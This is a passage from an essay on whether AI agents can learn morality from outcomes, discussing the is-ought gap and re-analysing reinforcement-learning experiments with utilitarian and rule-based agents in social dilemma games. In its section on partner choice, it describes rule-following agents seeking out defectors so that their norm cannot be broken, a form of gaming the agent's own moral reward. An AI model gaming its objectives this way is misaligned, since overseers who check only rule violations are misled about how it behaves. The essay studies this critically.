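After seeing exactly the same outcomes, the selfish agent would correctly conclude that it values its own payoff, and the Utilitarian that it values the total. Each would have discovered what the researchers decided to reward, but neither would have any evidence about whether the total is what morally matters.

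Wentworth (2025) separates values from morality in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He describes a person's values as whatever feels "yummy" to imagine, and Goodness as the messages people spread about what others should value. Asked in the comments about a sadist who loves torturing animals, he answers that the sadist might hold back for practical reasons, such as keeping friends, but that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. That "should" depends on what the agent wants, whereas people who think torture is wrong don't usually think it would become right if enough people enjoyed it.

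Wentworth also says that one has to work out at some point what counts as evidence about value. Treating reward as that evidence is an assumption, and using more reward to confirm it would be circular. Another commenter gives a reason to doubt the assumption. They find buying groceries for a sick friend mostly annoying, but still count helping sick friends among their values.

### Deriving an obligation from a promise

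The best-known attempt to deduce an "ought" from facts is John Searle's, from 1964. It goes roughly like this:

1. Jones tells Smith that he promises to pay him five dollars.
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle added conditions, for instance that Jones is speaking seriously and that nothing cancels the obligation. He mainly argued that promising is a way of taking on an obligation. If so, anyone who understands the word "promise" can infer what Jones ought to do from what Jones said.

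Boyles answers in a single sentence that the derivation still relies on ought-claims. The step from the promise to the obligation depends on the rules of promising, and an observer can report those rules without endorsing them. For example, under an old code of honour, a man challenged to a duel is obliged to fight. Both the challenge and the code are facts, but few people today would conclude that he really ought to fight. To conclude that Jones really ought to keep his promise, we need the further premise that people should honour the practice of promising.

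A defender of Searle could reply that promising, unlike duelling, isn't optional, because no society could function without it. That may be true, but the defender is then justifying promising by its benefits, which assumes that the benefits matter.

Even so, Searle's example shows how much an agent could learn about obligations from experience. If harvest agents developed a signal that committed the sender to throwing a berry on the next turn, and punished senders who failed to do so, a newcomer could work out what everyone owed. It could not work out in the same way whether the practice was good, because the strongest agents might be forcing starving ones to send the signal.

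### Moral facts as natural facts

Hardly anything we know about the world follows deductively from observations. Someone who has seen ten white swans in a park can reasonably expect the next one to be white, although nothing guarantees it. So perhaps a moral conclusion also only needs to be the best explanation of the evidence, and doesn't have to follow deductively.

Predictions, like moral conclusions, need an assumption beyond the observed outcomes, which is a fair reason not to treat this gap as a special defect of ethics. A prediction about swans, for example, assumes that unobserved swans resemble observed ones. But further observations can correct a mistaken prediction, as when the next swan turns out to be black. An agent that assumes its neighbours' deaths don't matter may never encounter an outcome that proves it wrong, because it can predict every death correctly and still hold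 that assumption.

Ethical naturalists think outcomes can do more than this. They hold that moral facts are part of the natural world, so wrongness might be, for example, the property of causing needless suffering. They can accept that morality can't be deduced from facts. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, even though nobody could have deduced it from the meanings of the words. If wrongness is a natural property, perhaps we can learn from experience which one it is, and so supply the moral premise that, according to the argument, is missing.

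The chemists, however, started with samples that everyone already called water. The matching procedure in ethics likewise starts with acts that people already judge to be wrong, and the aim is to find what those acts have in common. An agent that begins as a table of zeros has no such judgements. Researchers can provide some, but that means providing moral content.

Naturalists also face the problem of which property to choose. Suppose agents in one harvest world develop a signal for "bad" that they use for anything that lowers the total harvest, while agents in another use theirs for unequal shares. On a simple naturalist view, each signal refers to a different natural property, so the two groups are just talking about different things. Yet if they met and had to share a field, they would seem to disagree about how to live. Philosophers call this type of objection "Moral Twin Earth". Naturalists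 have replies to it, and the debate continues. But a naturalist designer can't leave the choice of property to the simulation, because the records contain both totals and shares.

Boyles raises a similar worry about natural law theory, which grounds morality in the nature of the world or of human beings. The theory comes in several versions, and he sees no clear way for an agent to choose between them.

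Some writers look to biology for the missing step. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* traces the origin of "ought" to evolution. Chemistry contains no goals, but living things behave as though they have them, and evolution tends to give social animals a sense of fairness and hostility towards those who act unfairly. This plausibly explains where moral feelings came from, but the author concedes that it leaves out the sense of "ought" that carries "normative authority". Only the engineer's sense remains, in which "we ought to use this beam" means that otherwise the bridge may fall down.

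### Morality as whatever sustains cooperation

A more ambitious proposal is that agents will find morality because they need it. In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, Hutchins (2024) imagines a group of agents with different goals, all of whom do better if they cooperate. Hutchins says they will be "forced to derive a protocol for cooperating", and calls this protocol a moral code. The code limits how agents may pursue their goals but does not determine what those goals are.

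The agents reach the code in three steps. Each agent first judges particular acts by whether they help or harm it. It then generalises these judgements into simple rules, such as that killing trading partners is bad. Finally, it considers what would happen if everyone could act the same way, and keeps the rules that would generally help agents pursue their goals. One of Hutchins's agents wants to turn the universe into paperclips and will kill anyone in its way. Its code fails the third step, and the other agents may join forces against it. Another agent wants profit. It may continue to trade but will probably have to accept rules against fraud and coercion.

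This is a good explanation of why many different groups might develop rules against killing, theft and lying. The last step, which Hutchins takes from Kant, is harder to justify, because a selfish agent needs a reason to move from "good for me" to "good for the group". The practical reason is that others will more readily accept a code that benefits everyone, but this applies only if they can refuse. An agent strong enough to take what it wants doesn't need their agreement. Agents too weak to help or harm anyone have nothing to bargain with, so in the harvest world an injured agent that can neither throw berries nor retaliate might get no protection, even though many people would think it has the strongest claim to help.

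Hutchins also applies the method to moral dilemmas. It permits diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, because a rule allowing anyone to commit murder for the greater good would lead to chaos. Yet diverting the trolley also kills one person to save five. The method gives different answers only if we first classify the push as murder and the diversion as something else, which is already a moral judgement.

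The proposed experiments don't remove the problem. In Hutchins's design, every simulated agent is born into a group whose moral code the researchers have assigned "by fiat". The agents learn to pursue their own goals under that code, while an evolutionary algorithm searches for codes that improve the group's fitness. Hutchins chose to assign the codes partly because the language models of 2024 probably couldn't negotiate them. Current models can negotiate in ordinary language, so researchers could now let agents draft their own codes. They would still have to decide what counts as fitness and who belongs to the group. Those decisions matter because a gang that robs outsiders may cooperate very well. As Kim and colleagues point out, a norm is not a valid ethical principle just because it evolved.

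### Humans also learned from experience

People learn their morals from experience too. Wentworth recalls first hearing about Goodness from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films. If machines can't make real moral judgements because they learn from facts, it seems that humans can't either.

One response is that humans start with evolved feelings such as empathy and a dislike of unfairness, whereas a new Q-learner starts with none. This difference is real, but it doesn't justify a moral conclusion. The existence of a feeling is just another fact, and evolution has also given people a tendency to favour their own group.

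A better response separates how someone came to hold a belief from what supports it. Most children learn from a teacher that seven times eight is fifty-six, but it would be true whatever the teacher said. Similarly, a person may learn from their parents that cruelty is wrong and later find reasons for thinking so, test the belief against other moral beliefs, and revise some of them. This process uses moral premises at every stage rather than deriving morality from facts alone, so human moral learning is not a counterexample to the argument.

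The comparison does show that Boyles goes too far when he says that bottom-up agents' moral judgements may be "empty of any ethical value". A child who says that stealing is wrong has made a moral judgement, even if the child can't justify it. The is-ought gap casts doubt on the claim that outcomes justified the judgement. Whether the agent can make moral judgements at all is a separate question.

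Agents built on language models are in some ways closer to the child than to the Q-learner, because their training text is full of moral claims and arguments that they can use as premises. But the text alone proves only that people have made these claims. Treating the claims as true requires assuming that human moral opinion is at least fairly reliable. That assumption is reasonable in many cases, but the agent did not discover it from the outcomes of its actions.

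### Agents that reason for themselves

Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, thinks that AI experiments could help settle questions in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality is and how anyone could know about it. He proposes building a "Scientist AI", an artificial researcher that has no human emotions and studies the world by the scientific method. After it had learned a great deal, people would inspect its internal states or stored knowledge. If they found something like "pain is bad", this would support the view that we can know right and wrong by observing the physical world. If they found nothing like that, or only a summary of human preferences, that view would lose support. Researchers could then change the design and try again.

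The experiment can be repeated, which is an advantage over armchair debate, but its results would be hard to interpret. An internal state that seems to represent "pain is bad" might represent only that animals avoid pain, or that pain often signals injury. Someone has to judge whether the state amounts to a moral belief, and people with different metaethical views may disagree.

Campolo has also proposed agents that start with a standard set by their designer and revise it by reasoning. In one version, a person asks a language model what loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) would make a model's outputs "more moral and less unethical", and then trains a new model with that function. This could be useful for improving a model, but it is weak evidence about morality because the first model learned what "moral" means from human writing. Campolo expects agents with different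 starting points to converge somewhat, but he doesn't know how much.

Campolo's boldest claim is that any conscious agent would act morally if it had enough knowledge. His argument, which he calls speculative, begins with an agent that can feel good and bad. Accurate beliefs are useful for most tasks, so the agent learns to reason well and to act on its conclusions. It knows from experience that extreme suffering seems to matter, and it learns that others can suffer too. Campolo then asks readers to imagine a button that would prevent a lot of suffering, first their own and then a stranger's, with no guilt, empathy or reward involved in the second case. He hopes they would press it both times, and takes this to suggest that suffering seems important to a rational agent whoever experiences it.

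However, readers of the thought experiment have already had a moral education, and telling them to set aside guilt and empathy doesn't undo it. The claim is about agents that may never have had one, and the dispute is over whether those agents would press the button for a stranger.

Campolo also argues that agents who conclude that nothing matters should still act morally. If they are right, they lose nothing by doing so, and if they are wrong, they may prevent something terrible, so even a small chance of being wrong should persuade them. This doesn't work against an egoist, who thinks that only its own suffering matters and so loses something by using resources to help strangers. Campolo replies that, with enough knowledge, egoists would see their preferences as the product of their own biases and look for a less arbitrary basis. But knowing where a preference came from need not weaken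 it; parents, for example, usually go on loving their children after learning why that love evolved.

Hume would have rejected the claim for a more general reason. He argued that moral beliefs move people to act and that reason alone cannot do this. On his view, more knowledge makes an agent better at getting what it already cares about. Campolo's agent starts out caring about its own pleasure and pain, so something besides knowledge would have to make it care about the pleasure and pain of others.

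The claim is also hard to test. Campolo says an AI that came to act morally without moral instructions would be evidence for the claim, and repeated failures would be evidence against it. Yet when critics mention people who behave cruelly, he answers that these people lack the relevant knowledge, such as what it is like to experience all the suffering in human history. A defender could say the same about any badly behaved machine. To make the test fair, researchers would have to specify in advance how much knowledge is enough. Campolo accepts that he might be wrong, and that very knowledgeable agents might all turn out to be selfish.

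### What agreement among agents would show

Suppose many artificial agents, after long learning and reflection, all concluded that it is wrong to take from the poor. The more likely they were to agree anyway, the less we would learn from their agreement.

An invented calculation makes the point. Say we give even odds that there are moral truths that such agents can discover, and a 0.9 probability that the agents will agree if there are. Now suppose they all learned from much the same human text, so that they would probably agree even if there were nothing to discover, with a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, after seeing them agree, the probability that there are discoverable moral truths is

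$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The agreement has barely changed anything. If the agents shared nothing that could explain it, the 0.8 would fall to 0.1 and the same calculation would give 0.90.

In practice, agents usually have much in common. Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text. Simulated agents often share a reward function or face the same payoffs, and if sharing berries benefits them in the long run, they may all learn to share for that reason alone. Campolo recognises the problem with training data and suggests training a model from scratch on different text. He also expects that some human bias will remain in any practical system, and notes that it would make the agents more likely to care about suffering. That bias would be useful for building well-behaved agents, but it confounds the evidence about metaethics.

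Researchers could make agreement more informative by varying whatever might explain it. They could train some agents in worlds where agents benefit from exploiting weak neighbours, leave moral writing out of the training text, and use several learning algorithms. They should also compare separate groups, because agreement within a group may be only a convention, like driving on the left. If each group settles on a single norm but the norms differ between groups, the groups' histories probably explain the difference.

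Suppose agents that profit from exploitation, and have never seen human moral writing, still come to protect the weak. Neither payoffs nor text could explain this remarkable result, but something other than moral truth might. For example, a neural network that represents its own hunger and its neighbour's hunger with the same internal features might learn to avoid both because it doesn't fully distinguish them. Disagreement among agents would also be inconclusive, since agents can fail to discover a moral truth that exists.

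### What agents can still learn from outcomes

The argument rules out only the claim that outcomes justify a norm by themselves. Someone who already accepts a moral premise can learn a lot from outcomes about what to do. A designer who thinks that deaths are bad might expect that a strict ban on taking other agents' berries would save lives. The simulation might show that the ban causes more deaths than it prevents, because starving agents can no longer take from those with plenty. The designer would then have a good reason to change the rule, based on both the result and the premise that deaths are bad. Outcomes can also reveal conflicts between values. If a rule increases the total harvest but leaves the poorest agent with less, people who care about both the total and the poorest agent will have to choose between them.

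Agents can learn a community's norms in a similar way, because which norms a community has is a matter of fact. Such facts often affect what is right. Kim and colleagues describe places where drivers may pull onto a main road without waiting for a gap, because the other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere the same manoeuvre could cause a crash. An autonomous car has to learn which kind of place it is in, then apply a principle about avoiding harm to decide what to do.

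Even describing a community's norms requires decisions that the data don't settle. Boyles takes three from the researcher Seth Baum, who asks whose views should count, how to measure them, and how to combine them into one result. The first question includes whether to count children, animals, or antisocial psychopaths. The method of measurement matters too, because votes and purchases can give different pictures of what the same people value. Researchers who report that their agents learned a community's norms should therefore state whose conduct the agents observed, how they measured it, and what they did when members disagreed.

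## Comparing outcome-based and rule-based learners in two-player games

If outcomes alone can't supply a moral premise, the designer has to build one in, either as an outcome to bring about or as a rule to obey. Experiments can show whether this choice changes what the agent learns to do. Two-player games are a good place to start because a researcher can write every payoff in a table of four cells and, before running the experiment, work out what each kind of agent should learn.

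### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If an outcome-based agent turns out kinder than a rule-based one, the difference in their ethics might be the cause, but so might a longer training run or a better view of the other player. Both agents should therefore face the same environment, use the same learning algorithm and settings, observe the same things and train for the same number of rounds. Ideally, they differ only in the reward formula or whatever else encodes the rule. A selfish agent trained under the same conditions provides a baseline.

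Comparing agents after equal training time can still be misleading, because some rewards are harder to learn from than others. If one agent has settled on a policy and the other's policy is still changing, the comparison partly measures learning speed. Researchers should train both agents until their policies settle, or at least publish the learning curves. Reward size also matters, because an agent that loses 5 points for the wrong move gets a much clearer signal than one that earns 5 points instead of 6.

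### Three ways to give an agent a rule

The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to put a penalty in its reward, as Tennant and colleagues do with their Deontological agent. That agent has no other source of reward, so it gains nothing by breaking the rule. If it also received its own payoff from the game, it would gain by breaking the rule whenever the extra payoff exceeded the penalty. Against a cooperator in their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating would earn it 3 and defecting would earn 4 − 5 = −1, so it would obey. But if a lone defector got 9 instead of 4, defecting would earn 9 − 5 = 4, and the agent would break the rule.

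In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) reward the agent only for its mission and write the norm separately, as a formula in a logic of obligation. The algorithm then searches for the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the formula. For example, a home-care robot might earn reward for getting through the medication reminder, the shower and breakfast quickly. The household may expect breakfast to follow the shower and medication to follow breakfast, except on fasting days, and may not want the robot to hurry anyone over their coffee. It is hard to balance all of this in a single reward, and Makarova and Abbas point to proofs that a single reward cannot capture some common goals.

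Such a constraint need not be absolute, because the formulas can contain probabilities. One of the paper's examples requires the agent to reach a goal while avoiding a pit with probability at least 0.5. A norm that required an agent to avoid stealing with probability 0.99 would allow a theft in one run out of a hundred.

Constraints also make a fair comparison harder. Makarova and Abbas prove that their algorithm reaches a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, but a very different policy might be better. So if the constrained agent earns less reward than an outcome-based one, either the rule lowers the reward or the search missed a better policy that also follows the rule. To check whether a policy meets a probability requirement, you also need to know the chances of moving from each state to the next, which a plain Q-learner isn't given.

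A third option is a separate program that checks what the agent does. If the checker blocks forbidden actions in advance, the agent will take none of them, whether or not it has learned to avoid them. Researchers can test whether it has learned by switching the checker off after training. Other checkers only judge actions afterwards. Alcaraz describes an earlier system, AJAR, in which judging agents score the learner's conduct against a moral value. The system combines that score with the ordinary reward, so in practice the learner again faces a penalty.

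Rules can also be hard to separate from outcomes, because a rule may itself be defined in terms of expected value. Makarova and Abbas use a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, which defines an agent's obligations as whatever holds when the agent takes the actions with the highest expected value. They describe their agent as maximising two value functions at once, one explicit in the reward and the other implicit in the norm.

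Whichever method the designer picks, the agent follows the designer's rule. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, says that the ethical approach belongs to the designers and that the agent may be "a rather thin version" of it. On Kant's view, a moral agent finds the moral law by reasoning and obeys it for its own sake. In machine ethics, the designer finds the law, and any respect for it is also the designer's, so the agent is a "mere rule follower". The designer of an outcome-based agent likewise chooses its utility function and decides how it calculates consequences. Experiments comparing these agents therefore can't settle the argument between Kant and the utilitarians. If a Deontological agent does badly, we can conclude at most that a research group's version of a rule did badly in the game they tested.

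### The 2023 experiment

The founding comparison, by Tennant and colleagues, had Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. In each game, both players choose at the same time and can't communicate.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | defector 4, cooperator 1 | 2 each |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 each | defector 5, cooperator 2 | 1 each |
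| Stag Hunt | 5 each | defector 4, cooperator 1 | 2 each |

A selfish player may defect out of greed, hoping to do better than a cooperating partner, or out of fear of being the only one to cooperate. Both motives apply in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma only greed applies, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating (2 points instead of 1). In the Stag Hunt only fear applies. Two hunters who trust each other can catch a stag, and neither gains by going after a hare alone, but a hunter who doubts the other will settle for the hare.

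The study used six agents. In the formulas below, "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs from the round.

| Agent | Reward for one round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | own |
| Utilitarian | own + other |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between own and other) / (own + other) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
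| Mixed virtue | half the equality reward, plus ½ for cooperating |

The comparison was fair in most respects, since every agent saw the pair of moves from the previous round and used the same table-based algorithm with the same settings. Each pair played 10,000 rounds. The agents moved entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero. The results below are the moves at the end of training in the 100 runs of each pairing, so one percentage point represents one run.

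The Utilitarian, Deontological, Kindness and Mixed agents behaved alike. They never exploited anyone in any game, and whenever two of them met, they cooperated in all 100 runs. In the next table they appear together as "cooperative agents".

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | both cooperate 100% | both cooperate 100% | both cooperate 100% |
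| Selfish and cooperative | Selfish exploits 100% | Selfish exploits 56–57% | Selfish exploits up to 43% |
| Two Selfish agents | both defect 100% | both cooperate 21% | both defect 36% |
| Selfish and Equality | both defect 100% | both cooperate 34% | both cooperate 45%, both defect 42% |
| Two Equality agents | both defect 50% | both defect 40% | both defect 48% |

The Equality agent behaved differently from the other moral agents. It exploited the cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 13% in the Stag Hunt, and it produced less equality than agents whose rewards did not depend on equality. Tennant and colleagues traced this to incomplete learning, since the agent slowly converged on full cooperation in longer runs. Giving all the agents the same training time therefore put this one at a slight disadvantage.

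### Learners that had not settled

The Selfish agent's learning also looks incomplete in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Its cooperative opponents never defect once they have settled. Against them in the Stag Hunt, it gets 5 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it should always cooperate, yet it was still defecting in up to 43% of runs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating 4, so it should always defect, but it cooperated in more than 40% of runs.

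The payoffs suggest a reason. Early in training the opponent's moves are close to random, and against a random opponent the average payoffs are:

| Game | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 | (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 |
| Stag Hunt | (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Selfish agent's rewards favour defection from the first round. In the other two games its two moves start out tied, and chance decides which one pulls ahead. An early lead can then sustain itself, because the table entries start at 0, far below their eventual values (50 for permanent cooperation in the Stag Hunt), and the entry for the move the agent makes more often rises faster. The Equality agent also starts from a tie. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its reward is 1 when the payoffs match and 0.4 when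 they don't, so either move averages 0.7 against a random opponent. Two Equality agents end in mutual defection half the time, which is about what a coin toss would produce.

This explanation is an inference from the payoffs, and longer runs would test it. If it is right, the Selfish agent's exploitation should rise towards 100% in the Volunteer's Dilemma and fall towards zero in the Stag Hunt. Until someone does those runs, the 40% figure in the Volunteer's Dilemma is only weak evidence that this game makes selfish agents more cooperative.

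### Why these games cannot separate the two kinds of agent

The Utilitarian and the Deontological agent behaved identically in all three games, and the total payoffs show that the Utilitarian had no reason to do anything else:

| Game | Opponent cooperates: total if the agent cooperates / defects | Opponent defects: total if the agent cooperates / defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
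| Volunteer's Dilemma | 8 / 7 | 7 / 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 / 5 | 5 / 4 |

In every pair the first number is larger, so the Utilitarian earns more in that round by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. None of the three games is a dilemma for this agent, and maximising the total leads to the same move as the rule "always cooperate". The experiment shows that both rewards can produce cooperation, but it can't show whether outcome-based and rule-based agents differ, because the researchers never put them in a situation where their choices should differ.

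The same arithmetic explains why both agents let a defector exploit them. A Utilitarian that cooperates with a constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 1 point a round, and the defector gets 4. Switching to defection would double the Utilitarian's own payoff to 2 but lower the total from 5 to 4, so cooperating is the best it can do by its own standard. The Deontological agent's reward doesn't include its own payoff, so it has no incentive to defect in return.

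A similar calculation explains the Mixed agent's behaviour. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns it 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 and defecting earns 0.5, so it cooperates. If equality has weight β and kindness 1 − β, cooperating with a defector earns 0.4β + (1 − β) and defecting earns β, so defection is the better reply only when β exceeds 0.625. When Tennant and colleagues tried different weights, they found that only a very high weight on equality made the agent more defensive.

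### The tie after a defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Deontological agent cooperated against the Selfish agent in all 100 runs, which is puzzling. The Selfish agent ends up defecting every time, and when the opponent has just defected, the Deontological agent's reward is zero whichever move it makes. It should therefore have no preference between cooperating and defecting.

Future rewards don't break the tie. The agent's table has eight entries, for two moves in each of four situations. Only two of them can ever change, namely the entries for defecting after the opponent has cooperated. The first time the agent does this, the entry becomes

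$$0 + 0.01 \times [-5 + 0.90 \times 0 - 0] = -0.05$$

and with repetition it sinks towards −5. The other six entries start at 0, and every update adds 0.01 × [0 + 0.90 × 0 − 0] = 0, because the agent can always avoid the penalty next time by cooperating. After a defection, then, the agent compares 0 with 0 for as long as training lasts.

So the outcome depends on how the program chooses between equal entries. Tennant and colleagues describe the agents as playing greedily, which means taking the move with the highest entry, but this doesn't specify how ties are broken. If the program broke ties at random, the Deontological agent would have been defecting against the Selfish one in about half of the runs by the end. Since it never did, something in the program must favour cooperation. The most likely cause is a common programming default that returns the first of several equally high entries,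 together with a list of moves that starts with "cooperate". This is an inference from the published results, but a replication could easily test it by listing "defect" first.

The order in which the two actions are listed, which decides ties, could overturn one of the study's main findings. The claim that rule-based agents are easy to exploit may depend as much on this tie-break as on the rule. If "defect" came first, the agent would cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, a strategy called tit for tat. A selfish opponent that always cooperated with it would earn 3 points a round, worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 with future rewards discounted. Always defecting would earn 4 points once and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, and alternating between the two would be worth about 25.8. The selfish player's best reply would therefore be to cooperate, although it is uncertain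 whether a Q-learner would find that reply.

The researchers also describe the norm as conditional cooperation, meaning that one cooperates with those who cooperate, but the agent cooperated unconditionally. Its designers had attached a penalty to only one half of the norm.

### Letting agents choose their partners

In the 2023 paper, Tennant and colleagues suggested partner choice as a next step and expected it to suit Utilitarians, who earn more from playing with cooperators. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested it in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. They kept the Selfish agent and four moral agents, dropped the Mixed agent, and added an antisocial opposite of each of the four. For instance, the Anti-Utilitarian earns more when the total is lower, and the Aggressive agent gets 5 points for every defection. Each population had sixteen agents,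 with eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types.

In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the others' latest moves, picked a partner and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone cooperator now got 0 instead of 1, and mutual defection gave each player 1 instead of 2. The agents used neural networks instead of tables. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

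The totals in this version are 6, 4, 4 and 2, so the Utilitarian still does best by cooperating whatever its partner does. By the end, about 70% of moves were cooperative in the population with a Utilitarian majority, compared with 60% in the one with a Deontological majority. The make-up of the populations can't explain the gap, because each had ten agents in total from the three types that learned to cooperate almost always (Utilitarian, Deontological and Kindness).

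The gap came from their choice of partners. Deontological agents mostly picked the Anti-Utilitarian and the Aggressive agent, which repeatedly defected against them. Tennant and colleagues explain that these were the safest partners, because the norm only forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated. A Deontological agent therefore could not break its norm with a partner who had just defected. The agents still made 5% of their moves at random, half of which would be defections. With a cooperative partner, a Deontological agent would therefore break its norm by accident in about 2.5% of rounds, losing an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points a round.

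This resembles the norm avoidance that Alcaraz warns about, except that here the agent is worse off for gaming its norm. Deontological agents earned less from the game than any other type, while the antisocial agents that exploited them did especially well. But the Deontological agents scored highly on their own moral reward, so a researcher who looked only at norm violations would have called their population a success.

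A population with a majority of Kindness agents, which are also rule-based, reached about 70% too, so the results don't show that outcomes make a better guide than rules. A Kindness agent earns its 5 points by cooperating with anyone, so it gains nothing by seeking out defectors. The problem came from a rule that punished violations, gave no credit for compliance and stopped applying when the partner was a defector.

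The tie after a defection reappears here in a different form. The Deontological agents cooperated with the defectors they had chosen, although the reward did not penalise defecting against them. A neural network rarely gives two moves exactly the same value, so list order is a less convincing explanation here than before. The penalty for defecting against cooperators may also have lowered the value the network gives to defecting against defectors, since it uses the same weights in both situations. If so, their cooperation with defectors was an unintended effect of training.

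Among Utilitarians, a Selfish agent cooperated only about 10% of the time in the second half of training. Among Equality agents, which cooperated only about 40% of the time themselves, it cooperated nearly as often as they did. So the agents that cooperated most were not the best at getting others to cooperate, perhaps because they tolerated any behavior.

Utilitarian agents also took longer than Deontological ones to learn to cooperate. A Utilitarian agent loses 2 points for the wrong move and a Deontological agent loses 5, but this probably doesn't explain the delay, because the overall results didn't change when the researchers tried smaller penalties. The same team has since given deontological and utilitarian rewards to language models, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025).

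### What a discriminating game must contain

A game can distinguish an outcome-based agent from a rule-based one only if the best outcome requires breaking the rule in at least one situation. In the three games of the 2023 study, the players' total payoff with one defector always lies between the totals for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so the Utilitarian always cooperates. If the total with one defector fell outside that range, the Utilitarian would sometimes defect.

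Two small changes to the original Prisoner's Dilemma would distinguish outcome-based from rule-based learners. In the first, a lone defector gets 6 points instead of 4, so defecting against a cooperator raises the players' total from 6 to 7. In the second, a lone cooperator loses a point instead of gaining one, so cooperating with a defector lowers the total from 4 to 3. Both games are still Prisoner's Dilemmas for a selfish player. Each cell below shows the best move, followed by the agent's reward for that move and its reward for the alternative.

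| Game and opponent | Utilitarian | Deontological | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone defector gets 6, opponent always cooperates | defect (7 against 6) | cooperate (0 against −5) | cooperate (5 against 0) |
| Lone cooperator gets −1, opponent always defects | defect (4 against 3) | no preference (0 against 0) | cooperate (5 against 0) |

The opponents in this test follow a script. If two Utilitarians played the first game against each other, their reward would be highest when exactly one of them defected, but they might play thousands of rounds without settling on which one. The result would then depend on their luck at coordinating as well as their ethics. Tennant and colleagues already used scripted opponents in a side experiment, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects, so this test would need little more than a new payoff table.

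The rule must also specify what the agent should do in the situation being tested. In the second game, the Deontological agent's choice would again depend on the tie-break, so the designer should first decide whether the norm requires, forbids or allows retaliation. If it requires retaliation, the designer should add a separate penalty for cooperating with a defector. If it allows either move, the researchers should break ties at random and say so.

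How far ahead the outcome-based agent looks can matter as much as the payoffs. Bench-Capon works through a version of Aesop's fable in which the ant works all summer and the grasshopper plays. In winter the ant has more food than it needs and can either feast or save the grasshopper's life. An agent that counts only this winter's consequences should give the food away, while one with the rule "don't feed those who chose not to work" should refuse. Bench-Capon notes that giving food also endorses idleness, and that a society may do better if everyone keeps to the norm of working. An agent that planned over many winters might refuse for those reasons, and the test would then not distinguish it from the rule-follower. The researcher therefore needs to calculate the best policy over the whole period that the agent can plan for, rather than for a single round.

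Games can create the same conflict when simulated lives are at stake instead of points. Morality Gym, a software package of simulated trolley problems, includes versions where the agent can push a person to stop the trolley. If pushing one person saves five, an agent that tries to save the most lives should push, and one with a rule against pushing people should not.

A single conflict may not be enough to identify an agent whose reward combines a rule with something else. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that earns its own payoff minus a 5-point penalty for breaking the rule would behave like a strict rule-follower. To tell them apart, researchers could train new agents on a series of games in which a lone defector gets 4, 6, 8 or 10 points. Against a reliable cooperator, the agent with the penalty should start to defect once that payoff passes 8, since 8 − 5 equals the 3 points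 it gets for cooperating. An agent under a strict constraint should keep cooperating however high the payoff, and a Utilitarian should already have switched at 6.

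## Comparing whole societies of agents in resource-sharing worlds

In a society that lives off a shared resource, an agent that strips a berry patch harms neighbours it never meets, whereas an agent's choices in a two-player game affect only one partner. Both players in that game are still there for the next round, but agents in a society can starve and drop out of the averages, which can make a cruel society look better than it was. Inequality can grow even if everyone behaves the same way, because some agents live closer to food than others. Agents may also copy, punish or avoid one another. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), selfish Q-learners came to cooperate once they could see one another's previous moves and choose whom to play with.

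The environment can also change which society does best. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that all-altruist populations did best where resources were scarce, while populations that were half altruistic and half selfish did better where resources were plentiful.

### Weighing one's own gain against everyone else's

*Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson, 2024) compared societies in its own version of Sugarscape, a simulation from 1996. A run starts with 250 agents on a grid. They gather and consume sugar and spice, and can trade, lend, reproduce, catch diseases and kill members of other tribes.

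Before acting, an agent scores every available action. It predicts how much sugar and spice each affected agent would gain or lose, giving less weight to gains that are uncertain or far off. It then adds up the predictions:

$$U(a) = s\,h_{\text{self}}(a) + (1-s)\sum_{\text{others}} h_j(a)$$

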